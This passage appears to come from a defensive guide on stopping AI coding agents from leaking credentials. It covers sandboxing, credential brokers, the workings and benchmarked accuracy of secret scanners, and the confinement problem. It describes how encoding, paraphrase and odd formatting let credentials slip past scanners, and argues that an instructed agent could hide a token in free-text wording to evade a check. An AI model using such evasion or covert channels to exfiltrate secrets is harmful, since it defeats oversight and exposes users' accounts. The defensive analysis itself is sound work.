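Brokers work best when the credential is in a predictable part of a web request. Docker's proxy substitutes a user-defined secret in the request's headers but not in its body. In Claude Code on the web, a script that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` directly gets the text `proxy-injected`. A placeholder like this doesn't work when a program needs the real value for a calculation. For example, some cloud services require the program to sign each request with a secret key, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid.

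The shop's test has this problem too, because it sends the database password through a database connection, which these web proxies can't alter. As with a hidden `.env` file, the simplest answer is a harmless password for a test database. Anthropic's cloud machines come with the database program PostgreSQL installed, so the agent could start an empty database inside the sandbox with an invented password. If the error message then ended up in a pull request, it would reveal nothing useful. This won't work for a test that needs the real orders.

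GitHub's engineers wanted workflow agents to have no access to secrets, which GitHub describes as a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. An almost empty container would be the safest place to run these agents, but a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and other tools that are already installed on the host machine. Installing them again in the container would duplicate the host's setup and require the firewall to allow more destinations.

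As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's whole file system, with empty folders laid over selected paths. The agent can run the installed tools but can't see what the empty folders cover. This protects only the paths GitHub thought to cover, so the agent could still read a credential file stored anywhere else. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a variant that shows the agent only some of the system folders but gives it the machine's home folder with write access. Many programs keep their credentials in the home folder, so the agent may be able to read any that earlier steps of the job left there.

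## How does a scanner recognise a credential?

Unless the developer gives the shop's test a harmless password, none of the measures described so far keeps `heron-42-quarry` out of the pull request. The remaining option is to search the description for the password before the description is sent.

A credential scanner is software that recognises credentials automatically. It may have the exact string to look for, but often it has only the format that a company such as GitHub gives its tokens, or general rules about what credentials look like.

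### Exact matching

The simplest scanner has a list of the credentials it should protect and searches the text for each of them. If a credential is long and unusual, a match is almost never a coincidence. But a password like `orders` would cause false alarms throughout the shop's code.

Willison (2026) explains in *scan-for-secrets 0.1* that he wrote a scanner because he publishes transcripts of his Claude Code sessions and worried that they might contain one of his keys. A plain search can miss a key because programs often rewrite special characters when they save text. In a web address, for example, `@` may become `%40`. The tool therefore also searches for each credential as it would look after common rewritings. Its documentation, PyPI's *Scan for secrets in files you plan to share*, lists five: the escaped forms used in JSON (a common data format), web addresses and HTML, doubled backslashes,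 and Unicode escapes. For each match, the tool prints the file, the line number and only the first four characters of the credential, so that its report doesn't leak the rest.

The list doesn't include Base64, which writes any data with 64 common characters. It turns `heron-42-quarry` into `aGVyb24tNDItcXVhcnJ5`. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, does look for Base64 when it removes secrets from job logs, but GitHub warns that this isn't reliable because a secret can be transformed in too many ways. Even Base64 alone can produce several versions of the same password, because it converts three characters at a time and the result depends on where the password starts. If a program encodes the shop's whole connection string, the output doesn't contain the 20 characters above.

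The scanner's success also depends on what the developer puts on the list. If the list contains only the whole connection string, the scanner catches the shop's error message, which includes the full string, but misses a message that includes only the password. If the list contains the password by itself, the scanner catches both. GitHub's *Secrets reference* similarly advises against storing structured data as a secret, because this can interfere with removing it from logs.

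Exact matching can't find a credential that nobody listed, such as a colleague's password in an old bug report or a key the model memorised in training. GitHub Actions removes only secrets that are used in the current job or have certain recognisable formats. GitHub's *About secrets* tells users to register any other sensitive value with the `add-mask` command.

The list is also a risk, since it puts all the credentials in one place. Willison's tool can instead store commands that fetch the credentials when the scan starts. The agent shouldn't be able to run those commands.

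### Patterns for provider formats

Many companies issue credentials in a fixed format. A classic GitHub personal access token, the kind in the shop's `.env` file, consists of `ghp_` and 36 letters and digits. A scanner can look for this format with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns:

```
ghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}
```

The square brackets contain the permitted characters, and the number in braces is how many of them must follow. This obviously invented token fits the pattern:

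```
ghp_EXAMPLEexampleEXAMPLEexample12000000
```

A scanner may have hundreds of patterns, and trying all of them on every line would be slow. GitLab, another company that hosts code, explains in its *Rule Development Process* that a rule can include keywords. The scanner first searches for these keywords, which is quick, and applies the rule's pattern only to text that contains one.

A scanner that doesn't have the credential can't work out its encoded versions in advance, so it has to decode the text. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes an option that finds Base64 and other encoded passages, decodes them and applies the rules to the result. Another scanner, documented in pkg.go.dev's *pleno dlp@v0.44.0*, also opens compressed archives, including nested ones, to a depth of four.

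Passwords have no fixed format, but connection strings do. The password comes after the user name and a colon, and before an `@`, so a rule can find `heron-42-quarry` by its position, whatever characters it contains. Database connection strings are among the formats that GitHub automatically removes from job logs. If the agent paraphrased the error message and mentioned only the password, a rule like this would miss it.

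A scanner's maintainers also have to update its patterns when a company changes its token format. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a new format for tokens that begin with `ghs_`, which it issues to apps and to automated jobs in GitHub Actions. The tokens grew from 40 characters to about 520 and now contain the app's number, an underscore and a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed piece of text containing dots. The old pattern, `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`, doesn't allow underscores or dots, so it fails soon after the prefix. In May, GitHub (2026) recommended `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which matches both formats.

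GitHub was mainly warning developers whose apps check a token's format, but a scanner with the old pattern has the same problem. It would miss the tokens that an agent running in GitHub Actions is likely to have access to, unless a separate rule for JWTs caught them. The change did not affect the shop's `ghp_` token.

### Checksums

A pattern matches any string of the right shape, including an invented token. Some tokens therefore contain a checksum, a few characters calculated from the others.

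Until 2021, many GitHub tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f). So are Git's commit hashes, the public and harmless identifiers of saved changes, and a scanner couldn't tell the two apart. In its account of the format it introduced that year, GitHub explains that it chose the underscore in `ghp_` partly because ordinary Base64 text never contains one. The company expected the prefix alone to bring the rate of false alarms down to 0.5%. It also made the last six characters a checksum, which a scanner can test as follows:

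1. Remove `ghp_` and divide the rest into 30 random characters and the six-character checksum.
2. Apply CRC32, a standard formula that turns any text into a number between 0 and 4,294,967,295, to the 30 characters.
3. Write that number in Base62, which uses the ten digits and both cases of the alphabet, and add zeros at the front if it has fewer than six characters.
4. Compare the result with the last six characters of the token.

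The code of an open-source scanner, Docs.rs' *keyhog-scanner 0.5.37*, follows this procedure. Only one of the 62⁶ (about 57 billion) possible six-character endings is correct for the first 30 characters, so a random string that fits the pattern has about a 1 in 57 billion chance of passing. The invented token above would pass only if CRC32 gave zero for its first 30 characters. The scanner can run the test without contacting GitHub.

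A checksum removes chance matches but not every false alarm. A token that its owner has cancelled still has a correct checksum, and because the formula is public, anyone can make a fake token that passes, for example to test a scanner. The check can also make a scanner miss a real leak. A real token with one character missing fails the test, even though a thief could use the checksum to work out the missing character.

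The method works only for companies that build checksums into their tokens. The package registry npm, which GitHub owns, adopted the same design, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format*. The new `ghs_` tokens carry a signature, but GitHub says outside programs can't verify it.

### Entropy

When a credential has no known format, a scanner can measure how random it looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, calculated from how often each character occurs in the string:

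H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string made up of one character, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The result is in bits per character. The word "password" has eight characters, and only "s" appears twice. For "s", p is 2/8, which adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. For each of the other six letters, p is 1/8, which adds 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The total is 0.5 + 6 × 0.375 = 2.75 bits per character.

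Entropy is highest when all possible characters are equally common. Hexadecimal text has only 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, requires 3.5 bits for credentials with no particular format, according to *Rare Not Random*, an article by its creator.

| String | Bits per character | Reaches 3.5? |
|---|---|---|
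| `mcjrx4` | 2.58 | No |
| `password` | 2.75 | No |
| `heron-42-quarry` | 3.46 | No |
| A commit hash | Usually about 3.7 | Yes |
| `abcdefghijklmnop` | 4.00 | Yes |
| A GitHub token | Usually about 4.7 | Yes |

A harmless commit hash therefore looks like a key, while the shop's working password scores just below the threshold. The password in the first row, from a public test collection, looks more random than "password" but scores lower because it is shorter. A string of n characters has at most log₂ n bits per character, so it needs at least 12 characters to reach 3.5.

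The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet score the full 4 bits. GitHub uses "entropy" in a different sense when it gives its tokens 178 bits. That figure is based on how the tokens are generated, with 30 characters chosen at random from a set of 62, which makes them practically impossible to guess. A scanner has only the finished string, so it can't determine how the characters were chosen.

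The result also depends on where the scanner cuts the text. The shop's whole connection string, at 4.40 bits, is well over the limit, but so are many ordinary web addresses.

Zach Rice, who created Gitleaks, now leads a successor called Betterleaks. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* identifies a new way of filtering candidates, called token efficiency, as the tool's most important technical change. The filter divides a string's length by the number of pieces a language model would split it into. These pieces are also called tokens, but are unrelated to access tokens. Common words form long pieces and unfamiliar strings break into many short ones, so a higher result means the string is more like ordinary text. "Hello World" has 11 characters in two pieces, or 5.5 characters per piece, while a made-up GitHub token of 24 characters breaks into 22 pieces, or 1.1. Rice treats values below about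 2.5 as suspicious.

This catches `mcjrx4`, which breaks into four pieces and so scores 1.5, but misses `password123` because it is made of familiar pieces. The Betterleaks filter also discards candidates that contain a common word of five letters or more. The shop's password contains "heron" and "quarry", so the filter would probably discard it.

### Surrounding words

A random-looking string is more suspicious after the word "password" than in a list of file versions. Gitleaks has a general rule that combines such clues with entropy. One version of it, in Debian's *generic.toml*, requires all of the following:

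1. One of nine words: `key`, `api`, `token`, `secret`, `client`, `passwd`, `password`, `auth` or `access`.
2. Soon after it, a sign that assigns a value, such as `=` or `:`.
3. A value of 10 to 150 characters, made up of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.
4. An entropy of 3.5 bits per character for that value.

The line `GITHUB_TOKEN=ghp_…` meets all four conditions. The shop's other line fails because neither `DATABASE_URL` nor the connection string contains any of the nine words. If the developer had called the variable `DB_PASSWORD` and stored only the password in it, `heron-42-quarry` would have met the first three conditions and failed the fourth by 0.04 bits. The third condition accepts values of 10 or 11 characters, although they are too short to meet the fourth.

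A string's surroundings can also show that it is harmless. grith's *Secret / credential scanning* describes a scanner that ignores commit hashes, checksums in lists of installed packages and sample keys in manuals. These exceptions could hide real credentials, so each has a test to check that a real secret in the same place still raises an alarm. The scanner also gives general rules less weight in minified files, whose compressed code looks almost random.

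### Asking the provider

A scanner can also find out whether a suspected credential works by trying it. The documentation for pleno dlp shows how a rule can do this. It contains a web address and a template for the request, and the scanner inserts the string it has found:

```
Authorization: Bearer <the suspected credential>
```

If the server returns status code 200, which means success, the scanner marks the credential as verified. If it returns 401 or 403, which mean the server refused the request, the credential stays unverified. The scanner records a failed connection separately, because it doesn't show whether the credential is valid.

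A success is strong evidence that a credential is valid, but a refusal is weaker evidence that it isn't, because code 403 can mean that the server recognised the credential but its owner lacks permission for that request. Some credentials are also hard to try. To check `heron-42-quarry`, the scanner would have to log in to the shop's database, which may accept connections only from certain machines.

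A tool that reports only verified credentials therefore produces few false alarms but drops every credential it couldn't check. In an example configuration for its Agentic Workflows, GitHub runs the scanner TruffleHog in this mode on the agent's output. If the shop's developer did the same, TruffleHog would report a working GitHub token but might not report the database password.

The check also sends the credential to a company. If the scanner has identified the provider correctly, that company already has the credential, but its logs will show when it was used and from which address. If the scanner has guessed wrong, it has given one company a credential for another company's service. Whoever writes the rules decides where the strings go, so a malicious rule could send every suspected credential to an attacker. And if the credential belongs to a stranger, the check logs in with it without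 the stranger's permission.

### Planted decoys

A developer can also plant decoy credentials, or canaries, for the scanner to find. A canary is a string that looks like a credential but has no legitimate use. The scanner searches the output for that exact string. Nobody has a reason to copy it, so a match means that something has read the place where it was planted. Chen and colleagues used the same idea in their study of agent skills, giving each fake credential a unique marker.

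The shop's developer could add a third line to `.env` with a decoy, an invented key for a backup service. If the decoy appeared in a pull request, the agent would probably have copied the whole file, and the developer should replace the two real credentials even if the scanner hadn't found them. The decoy would not have revealed the original leak, because the error message quoted only the connection string.

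Other decoys are working credentials for an empty account that alerts its owner when anyone logs in. These can reveal a theft even if the thief encoded the string to get it past a scanner, because the thief has to decode it before using it. But the alert comes after the leak, and only if the thief tries that credential. A scanner that checks credentials with their providers can also trigger the alert by accident.

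### A language model as judge

A scanner cannot recognise some passwords without reading the sentence around them. *What's Your Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of "Butterfly", which could appear as a password in instructions for logging in to a computer or as an ordinary word in a remark about the insect's colour. The word has the same characters and entropy in both sentences.

A language model can use the text around a possible credential to recognise it. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes how the company built a detector for ordinary passwords, which it released in October 2024. The prompt describes the kind of problem to look for, includes a file's contents and location, and specifies an exact format for the answer so that another program can process it. In GitHub's first trials, the detector failed badly on file types that rarely appear in models' training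 data. Asking the same model several times made its answers more consistent but no more precise. Having GPT-4 confirm the findings of the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo helped more. Both models are now old, but pairing a cheap model with a better one is still common.

GitHub also saved computing power by skipping code files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in their path, because it didn't expect to find credentials there. But in one of the shop's leaks described at the start, the agent wrote the connection string into the test file because it had no access to `.env`. This detector would have skipped that file, so only GitHub's pattern rules could have caught the leak.

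More recently, GitHub improved the step in which a model confirms or rejects candidates. According to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, the model now receives a few facts about how the program uses a value instead of the whole file. For example, a string that the program stores in a variable and later passes to a database client is probably a real credential, while one that nothing uses may be a placeholder. This works well for code, but a pull request description has no program to trace, so the model has to rely on the wording.

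A hosted model also sends every credential it checks to the company that hosts it. That may not matter if the same company hosts the agent's model, because it already has the agent's context. Otherwise, the scan exposes the credential to another company.

Smaller models can run on the developer's own machines. Gupta's tool, DeepPass2, first uses pattern rules to find credentials with a known format and remove them from the text. A small model called XLM-RoBERTa then searches the rest for passwords, in chunks of 300 to 400 tokens, and a large model checks the results. Gupta didn't want the large model to do the whole search, because it costs more, can miss things in long documents and may report passwords that aren't there.

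To train the small model, Gupta had language models write practice documents, but the passwords they made up, such as `vaultKey2023!`, were too easy to spot. He therefore inserted real passwords from old data breaches into prepared sentences. The hardest to detect were innocent-looking phrases like `ILoveMyCity`, because they consist of ordinary words, as the shop's password does.

*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) uses a language model to turn each candidate string into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar strings get similar lists. A second, much simpler network then uses these numbers to sort the candidate into one of eight categories, such as passwords or private keys.

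### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI distributes free of charge, marks credentials and personal information directly in the text, without needing pattern rules to find candidates first. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* how they made it from a language model that predicted the next token. They replaced the last layer, which chose the next token, with one that labels each token in the input. They also let the model use the text on both sides of a token, whereas a model that writes text has only what came before. Privacy Filter labels the whole text in one pass, and it can't invent a password because it only labels existing text.

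The model gives each token a score for each of 33 labels. One label is for ordinary text. Each of the other 32 combines one of eight kinds of sensitive information with one of four positions: the beginning, inside or end of a passage, or a complete passage by itself. The eight kinds include names, addresses and account numbers, as well as a kind called "secret", which covers passwords, API keys and other credentials.

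A second step joins the labels into passages. Suppose the model divides the shop's password into seven tokens: `her`, `on`, `-`, `42`, `-`, `qu` and `arry`. It labels most of them with fairly high confidence, but it gives `42` a 55% chance of being ordinary text and a 40% chance of being inside a secret. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately would leave `42` visible in the middle of a hidden password. The labels would also make no sense as a sequence, because the first part of the secret would have no end and the second part would have no beginning.

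The decoder therefore compares whole sequences and allows only those that make sense. If `42` is ordinary text, the hyphen before it has to end one secret and the hyphen after it has to begin another. Suppose the model gives each of these a chance of 5%, and a 90% chance that each hyphen is inside a secret. The two options then compare like this:

| Reading of `-42-` | Combined score |
|---|---|
| All inside one secret | 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.324 |
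| Ordinary text between two secrets | 0.05 × 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001 |

The first option scores much higher, so the filter hides the whole password. Seven tokens with 33 possible labels each have about 43 billion label sequences, too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the same answer with much less computation by moving through the text and keeping only the best sequence leading to each label. The real decoder also adds scores for moving from one label to the next. Users can adjust these scores so that the filter misses less but hides more text by mistake, or the reverse.

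The model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. It can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the text doesn't have to go to another company. OpenAI trained it to distinguish real credentials from examples and placeholders, so it should ignore the invented GitHub token. However, de Bourcy and colleagues warn that it sometimes hides sample credentials and can miss credentials in unfamiliar formats.

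Like Gupta's tool, the filter depends heavily on context. In OpenAI's tests, it found about twice as many secrets when a clue such as the word "password" came just before them as when there was none. It did worse as the distance grew between a value and the sentence that explained it. OpenAI attributes this to a lack of such examples in the training data, but the model's design may also limit how far away a clue can be. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but its layers combine information only from tokens up to 128 places away. If all eight layers have this limit, a clue can't influence the label of a token more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 places away.

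### The shop's credentials, method by method

Suppose the agent has copied both lines of the `.env` file into the pull request, along with an example line that assigns the invented token to `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The first two results in each row should be alarms, and the last should not.

| Method | Database password | Shop's GitHub token | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Found if listed | Found if listed | Ignored |
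| Patterns | Found only by a rule for connection strings | Found | False alarm |
| Pattern with checksum | No checksum to test | Found | Rejected |
| Entropy of the string alone | Missed (3.46 bits) | Found | False alarm (3.97 bits) |
| Gitleaks' general rule | Missed | Found | False alarm |
| Asking the provider | Confirmed only if the scanner can log in to the database | Confirmed | Rejected |
| Planted decoy in `.env` | Not found, but the decoy shows that the file leaked | Same | Ignored |
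| Language model as judge | Probably found | Probably found | Probably rejected |
| Privacy Filter | Probably found | Probably found | Probably ignored |

The entries for the two learned methods are expectations based on the methods' design. The decoy row covers the case where the agent also copied the decoy line.

Scanners usually run several of these methods in sequence. Pattern matching finds candidates, the scanner uses entropy and surrounding words to remove the unlikely ones, and a provider or a language model checks the rest. The later steps only remove candidates, so they can't recover a password that the first step missed. If the agent had mentioned `heron-42-quarry` without the rest of the connection string, a scanner that began with patterns would probably have missed it. Exact matching would still have found it if the developer had put the password itself on the list.

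## How accurate are credential scanners, and what happens when a credential changes form?

A scanner can miss a real credential, or it can raise an alarm over a harmless string. Recall is the share of real credentials that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. A scanner that flags every string has perfect recall and terrible precision, while one that flags a single obvious key has perfect precision and finds almost nothing. Researchers therefore often combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only if both are high:

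F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives false alarms and missed credentials equal weight, though they rarely do equal harm. The shop's developer may lose a minute to a false alarm over a pull request, but a missed password can keep working for years.

### Lines, tokens and whole passwords

CredData, a collection of public code that Samsung released for testing scanners, contains 4,583 real credentials in 19,459,282 lines, or about one in every 4,200 lines. Biringa and Kul list the results of seven scanners on it. All seven have an accuracy of 0.999, but their F1 scores range from 0.017 to 0.858. Accuracy is almost useless here because a scanner that never raised an alarm would still classify about 99.98% of the lines correctly.

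The best of the seven was CredSweeper, which Samsung also makes, with a precision of 0.916 and a recall of 0.807. About half of Gitleaks' alarms were real (0.525), and it found about a quarter of the credentials (0.244). Biringa and Kul report an F1 of 0.985 for their own model, but it sorts strings into eight kinds of credential and has no category for harmless strings. Its score therefore seems to measure how well it tells a password from a private key, which is a different and easier task than finding credentials.

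CredData probably overstates every tool's recall. Its creators found candidates with keyword searches and existing scanners, then reviewed them by hand. A credential that both methods missed isn't labeled in the dataset, so failing to detect it doesn't lower a tool's measured recall.

De Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI tested Privacy Filter, the company's small model for marking sensitive text, on part of the same collection. When they counted tokens (pieces of text), precision was 0.747, so about a quarter of the tokens it marked were harmless. Recall was 0.965 and F1 was 0.842. F1 fell to 0.617 when they counted only passages whose beginning and end were exactly right.

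Suppose the filter hides the first six of the seven tokens in the shop's password and leaves `arry` visible. It gets credit for six tokens but none for the passage. It would also get no credit for the passage if it hid the whole password and the quotation mark after it, even though hiding the extra mark does no harm. Token counts favor long credentials. A private key can run to hundreds of tokens, so finding one can make up for missing dozens of short passwords, and more than a fifth of CredData's credentials are private keys. Neither count measures how often a thief could use the text left visible.

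### A test set that was half credentials

Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) reported much higher scores in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*. They used SecretBench, a set of 97,479 strings found by searching 818 GitHub repositories with 761 patterns. Reviewers had labelled 15,084 of the strings as real credentials. The researchers trained several small language models to judge whether a string was a real credential, using the 200 characters around it, and tested them on 1,500 real credentials and 1,500 harmless strings.

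The best model, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, made 4 false alarms and missed 37 credentials, for an F1 of 0.985. Without the extra training on labelled examples, the same model scored 0.41 with no examples in its prompt and 0.79 with several. The trained model is small enough to run on a company's own machine, and it took about a fifth of a second per string on a powerful graphics card.

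The model received only strings that matched at least one of the 761 patterns, so the 37 misses don't include credentials that the patterns missed. SecretBench contains 5,791 private keys but only 150 passwords and 162 database and server addresses, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise `heron-42-quarry`. The researchers also seem to have divided the strings at random rather than by repository. If so, the model may have trained on code very similar to the code in its test.

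Some of the errors were disagreements about what counts as a credential. The model treated certain payment keys as public, as their provider's documentation does, while SecretBench labelled them sensitive. Rahman and colleagues also praise the model for ignoring a login function that accepts the user name "user123" and the password "password", because such values lack the randomness of real secrets. But the password would work if that function were in use, so a scanner trained to this standard would overlook some of the weakest passwords people choose.

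### Nine scanners on one company's websites

Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on code that websites send to visitors' browsers. The material came from an authorised security review of one organisation, which found live credentials in 113 of about 2,000 web applications and other sites. The answer key contained 194 different credentials, each counted once however often it appeared. These are the results for four of the scanners:

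| Scanner | Credentials found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78.4% | 20.6% |

SecretFinder, which relies on patterns, found almost as many credentials as TruffleHog, but its false alarms far outnumbered them because its patterns also matched the long identifiers that build tools put in website code. Titus checks whether a string appears where a credential would be expected. This kept false alarms down, but Titus missed four in five credentials, partly because website code is usually compressed, which removes descriptive variable names.

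Gorijala wrote SecretSifter, the winning tool. The answer key came mainly from a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had no access to the scanners' results. A model from another company checked its findings, and a human analyst added 27 credentials that Claude had missed. None of the nine scanners found any of those 27.

These precautions don't remove SecretSifter's main advantage. Gorijala (2026) acknowledges in *SecretSifter* having developed parts of the tool already knowing the kinds of credential this organisation used. In a follow-up on a slightly different set of 198 values, the best of the other scanners were statistically level with SecretSifter on unencrypted text once they had six extra rules for common formats. The margin in the table is therefore a poor guide to how the tools would compare at another company.

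The two papers also disagree about the settings. The September paper says that TruffleHog, SecretFinder and Titus ran with the six extra rules, but the November paper reports identical counts for them and calls the settings default. The discrepancy matters because the extra rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 credentials in the September paper. A company may gain more by adding rules for its own credential formats than by switching scanners.

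### Why balanced test sets mislead

Half the strings in Rahman and colleagues' test were real credentials. The proportion is far lower in an agent's ordinary output, so the scanner's precision is lower there even if it works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose a scanner checks a million outputs, such as replies, commits and comments, and 1 in 1,000 contains a credential. The scanner has 95% recall and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless outputs.

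- Of the 1,000 outputs with a credential, it catches 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless outputs, it flags 9,990.
- Its precision is 950 / (950 + 9,990), or 8.7%.

More than nine alarms in ten are therefore false. If a person spent one minute on each, checking them all would take 182 hours. The same scanner would look excellent in a balanced test:

| Share of outputs with a credential | Precision |
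|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Recall is 95% in every row, and only the number of harmless texts changes. When 1 in 1,000 texts contains a credential, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has published the true rate for agents' output. The rate is probably higher in public commits. GitGuardian found about 15 credentials per 1,000 public commits in 2025. At that rate, the scanner's precision would be at most 59%, and lower if some commits contained several credentials, because fewer commits would then contain any.

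The trained Llama model had a much lower false-alarm rate, at 4 in 1,500, or 0.27%. Even so, if 1 in 1,000 strings were a credential, only about 27% of its alarms would be real. Because the false-alarm rate is based on only four errors, that share could be anything from about one in eight to more than half. The model also judges individual strings rather than whole outputs, so a long pull request with ten suspicious strings gives it ten chances to raise a false alarm.

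### What it costs to remove false alarms

The number of false alarms depends as much on the text being scanned as on the tool. *Argus* (2025) counted false alarms in ten popular GitHub repositories and found 635 from Gitleaks, 370 from TruffleHog and 131 from Whispers, which covers fewer languages and file types. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) compared Gitleaks and TruffleHog with her own scanner. On 700 harmless lines put together for the test, her scanner raised 17 false alarms and the other two raised none. On 292,527 lines from four real projects, hers raised 10, Gitleaks 61 and TruffleHog 68.

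One of the four projects was Mishra's own, and her scanner skips the parts of it that are full of test credentials. Without that project, the counts were 10, 12 and 27. The order still reversed, so running scanners on your own text is a better way to compare their false alarms than relying on a published ranking.

Having a language model review each alarm can reduce false alarms. GitHub's improved review step removed 75.76% of the alarms that customers had confirmed were false, against a target of 65%. In the example of a million outputs, this would leave about 2,420 of the 9,990 false alarms and raise precision from under 9% to 28%, provided the step removed no alarms about real credentials.

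GitHub's test can't show whether that condition holds, because it contained only false alarms. A step that deleted every alarm would have scored 100%. GitHub says detection remained strong but gives no recall figure. The test's size is also unclear, since the announcement mentions both "hundreds" of alarms and 1,500.

Reporting only credentials that the provider confirms also avoids most false alarms, but GitGuardian found that a company that ranked its alarms by this check alone would miss 46% of critical credentials, because no automatic check exists for them. The figure covers open cases among business customers on its US service. GitGuardian defines "critical" as a score of at least 85 out of 100 on its own risk scale, and it sells a product that ranks credentials this way, so there is reason for some caution about the exact percentage. Still, some credentials do lack an automatic check,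 including the shop's database password.

Reviewing everything else isn't a simple solution either. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million credentials that it can't validate. It rates about 17,000 of them critical and another 80,000 high risk, so it considers more than nine in ten less urgent. A small team that treated them all alike would spend most of its time on the less urgent ones.

### Lost clues and unusual formatting

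De Bourcy and colleagues also tested Privacy Filter on short texts that other language models had written. In one set, a clue came just before the sensitive value, as in "The database password is" followed by the password. In another, the clue came afterwards, and in a third there was only the value. Recall for credentials varied widely:

| Position of the clue | Recall for credentials |
|---|---|
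| Before the value | 0.708 |
| After the value | 0.416 |
| No clue | 0.361 |

The filter's precision in these tests was at least 0.987, so almost everything it marked as a credential was one. But it missed nearly three in ten credentials even with a clear clue in the best position, while its recall on CredData was 0.965. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the texts differ and long private keys raise the CredData figure. Still, a pull request description is ordinary prose, perhaps with a pasted error message, so a developer shouldn't assume the filter will do as well there as it does on code.

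The filter's recall also depends on formatting, and ranged from 0.631 to 0.976 over nine variations. The lowest figure came from 270 examples with unusual spacing, where the filter missed more than a third of the sensitive text. That figure covers all eight kinds of sensitive information, and OpenAI gives no separate one for credentials. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that the filter can miss credentials that are split up by the surrounding code.

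A company can retrain the filter on its own material. On a collection of legal and medical questions, training on a tenth of the available examples raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.962. This shows that the model adapts easily, but the test included personal information and no credentials, so it doesn't measure how much retraining would improve recall for passwords.

Other detectors have similar trouble. *PRISM* (2026), a study of leaks between cooperating agents, tested ten detection methods on credentials that had changed form, and the detection rate of one trained model fell from 85% to 1%. A scanner can be built to recognise a changed credential, but only if somebody anticipates the change. In Gorijala's website test, 37 of the 194 credentials were encrypted, with the decryption key in the same code. SecretSifter found all 37 because it has a component for that kind of encryption, and the other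 eight scanners found none.

### The confinement problem

Adding more rules can't close this gap completely. Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes the underlying difficulty. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program passes none of the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to files and messages isn't enough because, for example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could use the bill's details to convey something about the data.

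Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it has a proper purpose. He distinguished it from covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. The shop's pull request is also a legitimate channel. The agent has to write a description, and strangers may be able to read it.

A character chosen at random from 62 letters and digits carries log₂ 62, or about 5.95, bits of information. A token of 40 such characters carries 40 × 5.95, or about 238, bits, as much information as 238 answers to yes-or-no questions. The shop's GitHub token carries 178 bits.

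That is very little compared with the freedom a writer has in wording a text. In 1951, Claude Shannon, who devised the entropy formula that scanners use, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter once its regularities are taken into account. By that estimate, there are as many ways to write a few hundred letters of ordinary prose as there are possible tokens, and many pull request descriptions are longer than that.

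If a pattern check lets through N different texts, a writer who can choose freely among them can convey up to log₂ N bits by the choice alone, as long as the reader knows what each choice means. There are 62⁴⁰ possible tokens, or about 5 × 10⁷¹. If N is at least that large, every possible token can be represented by a different text that the check lets through.

Stricter rules make N smaller, but a useful check must still accept ordinary descriptions of code changes, and there are enough of those to keep N far too large. Replacing the patterns with a language model doesn't solve this, because the model must also accept some texts and reject others. A clean scan therefore can't guarantee that free text carries no part of a credential. OpenAI's advice for Privacy Filter is consistent with this, as de Bourcy and colleagues list "treating unredacted output as safe for release" among the tool's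 misuses.

The counting argument shows that a token could be passed on in this way, but not how likely that is. The writer and the reader need a shared method, which an attacker who can give the agent instructions may be able to arrange. The model also has to follow that method without mistakes, and the argument doesn't show how reliably it would.

There are two ways to get a firmer guarantee. One is to limit what the agent can write. If it may report only "passed" or "failed", the wording of each report can convey at most one bit, although a long series of reports could convey many. This works for a test result but not for a pull request. The other way is to keep the credential from the agent, as a credential broker does. An agent with no information about a random token can't reveal it, however freely it writes.

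### Are most leaks accidental and unaltered?

A developer might reply that this limit hardly matters in practice, because most credentials leak by accident and in their original form. Some evidence supports this. GitGuardian attributes the leaks it finds mainly to people making quick decisions under pressure. In Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills, carelessness was far more common than malice. The shop's leak was also an accident, and it left the connection string intact.

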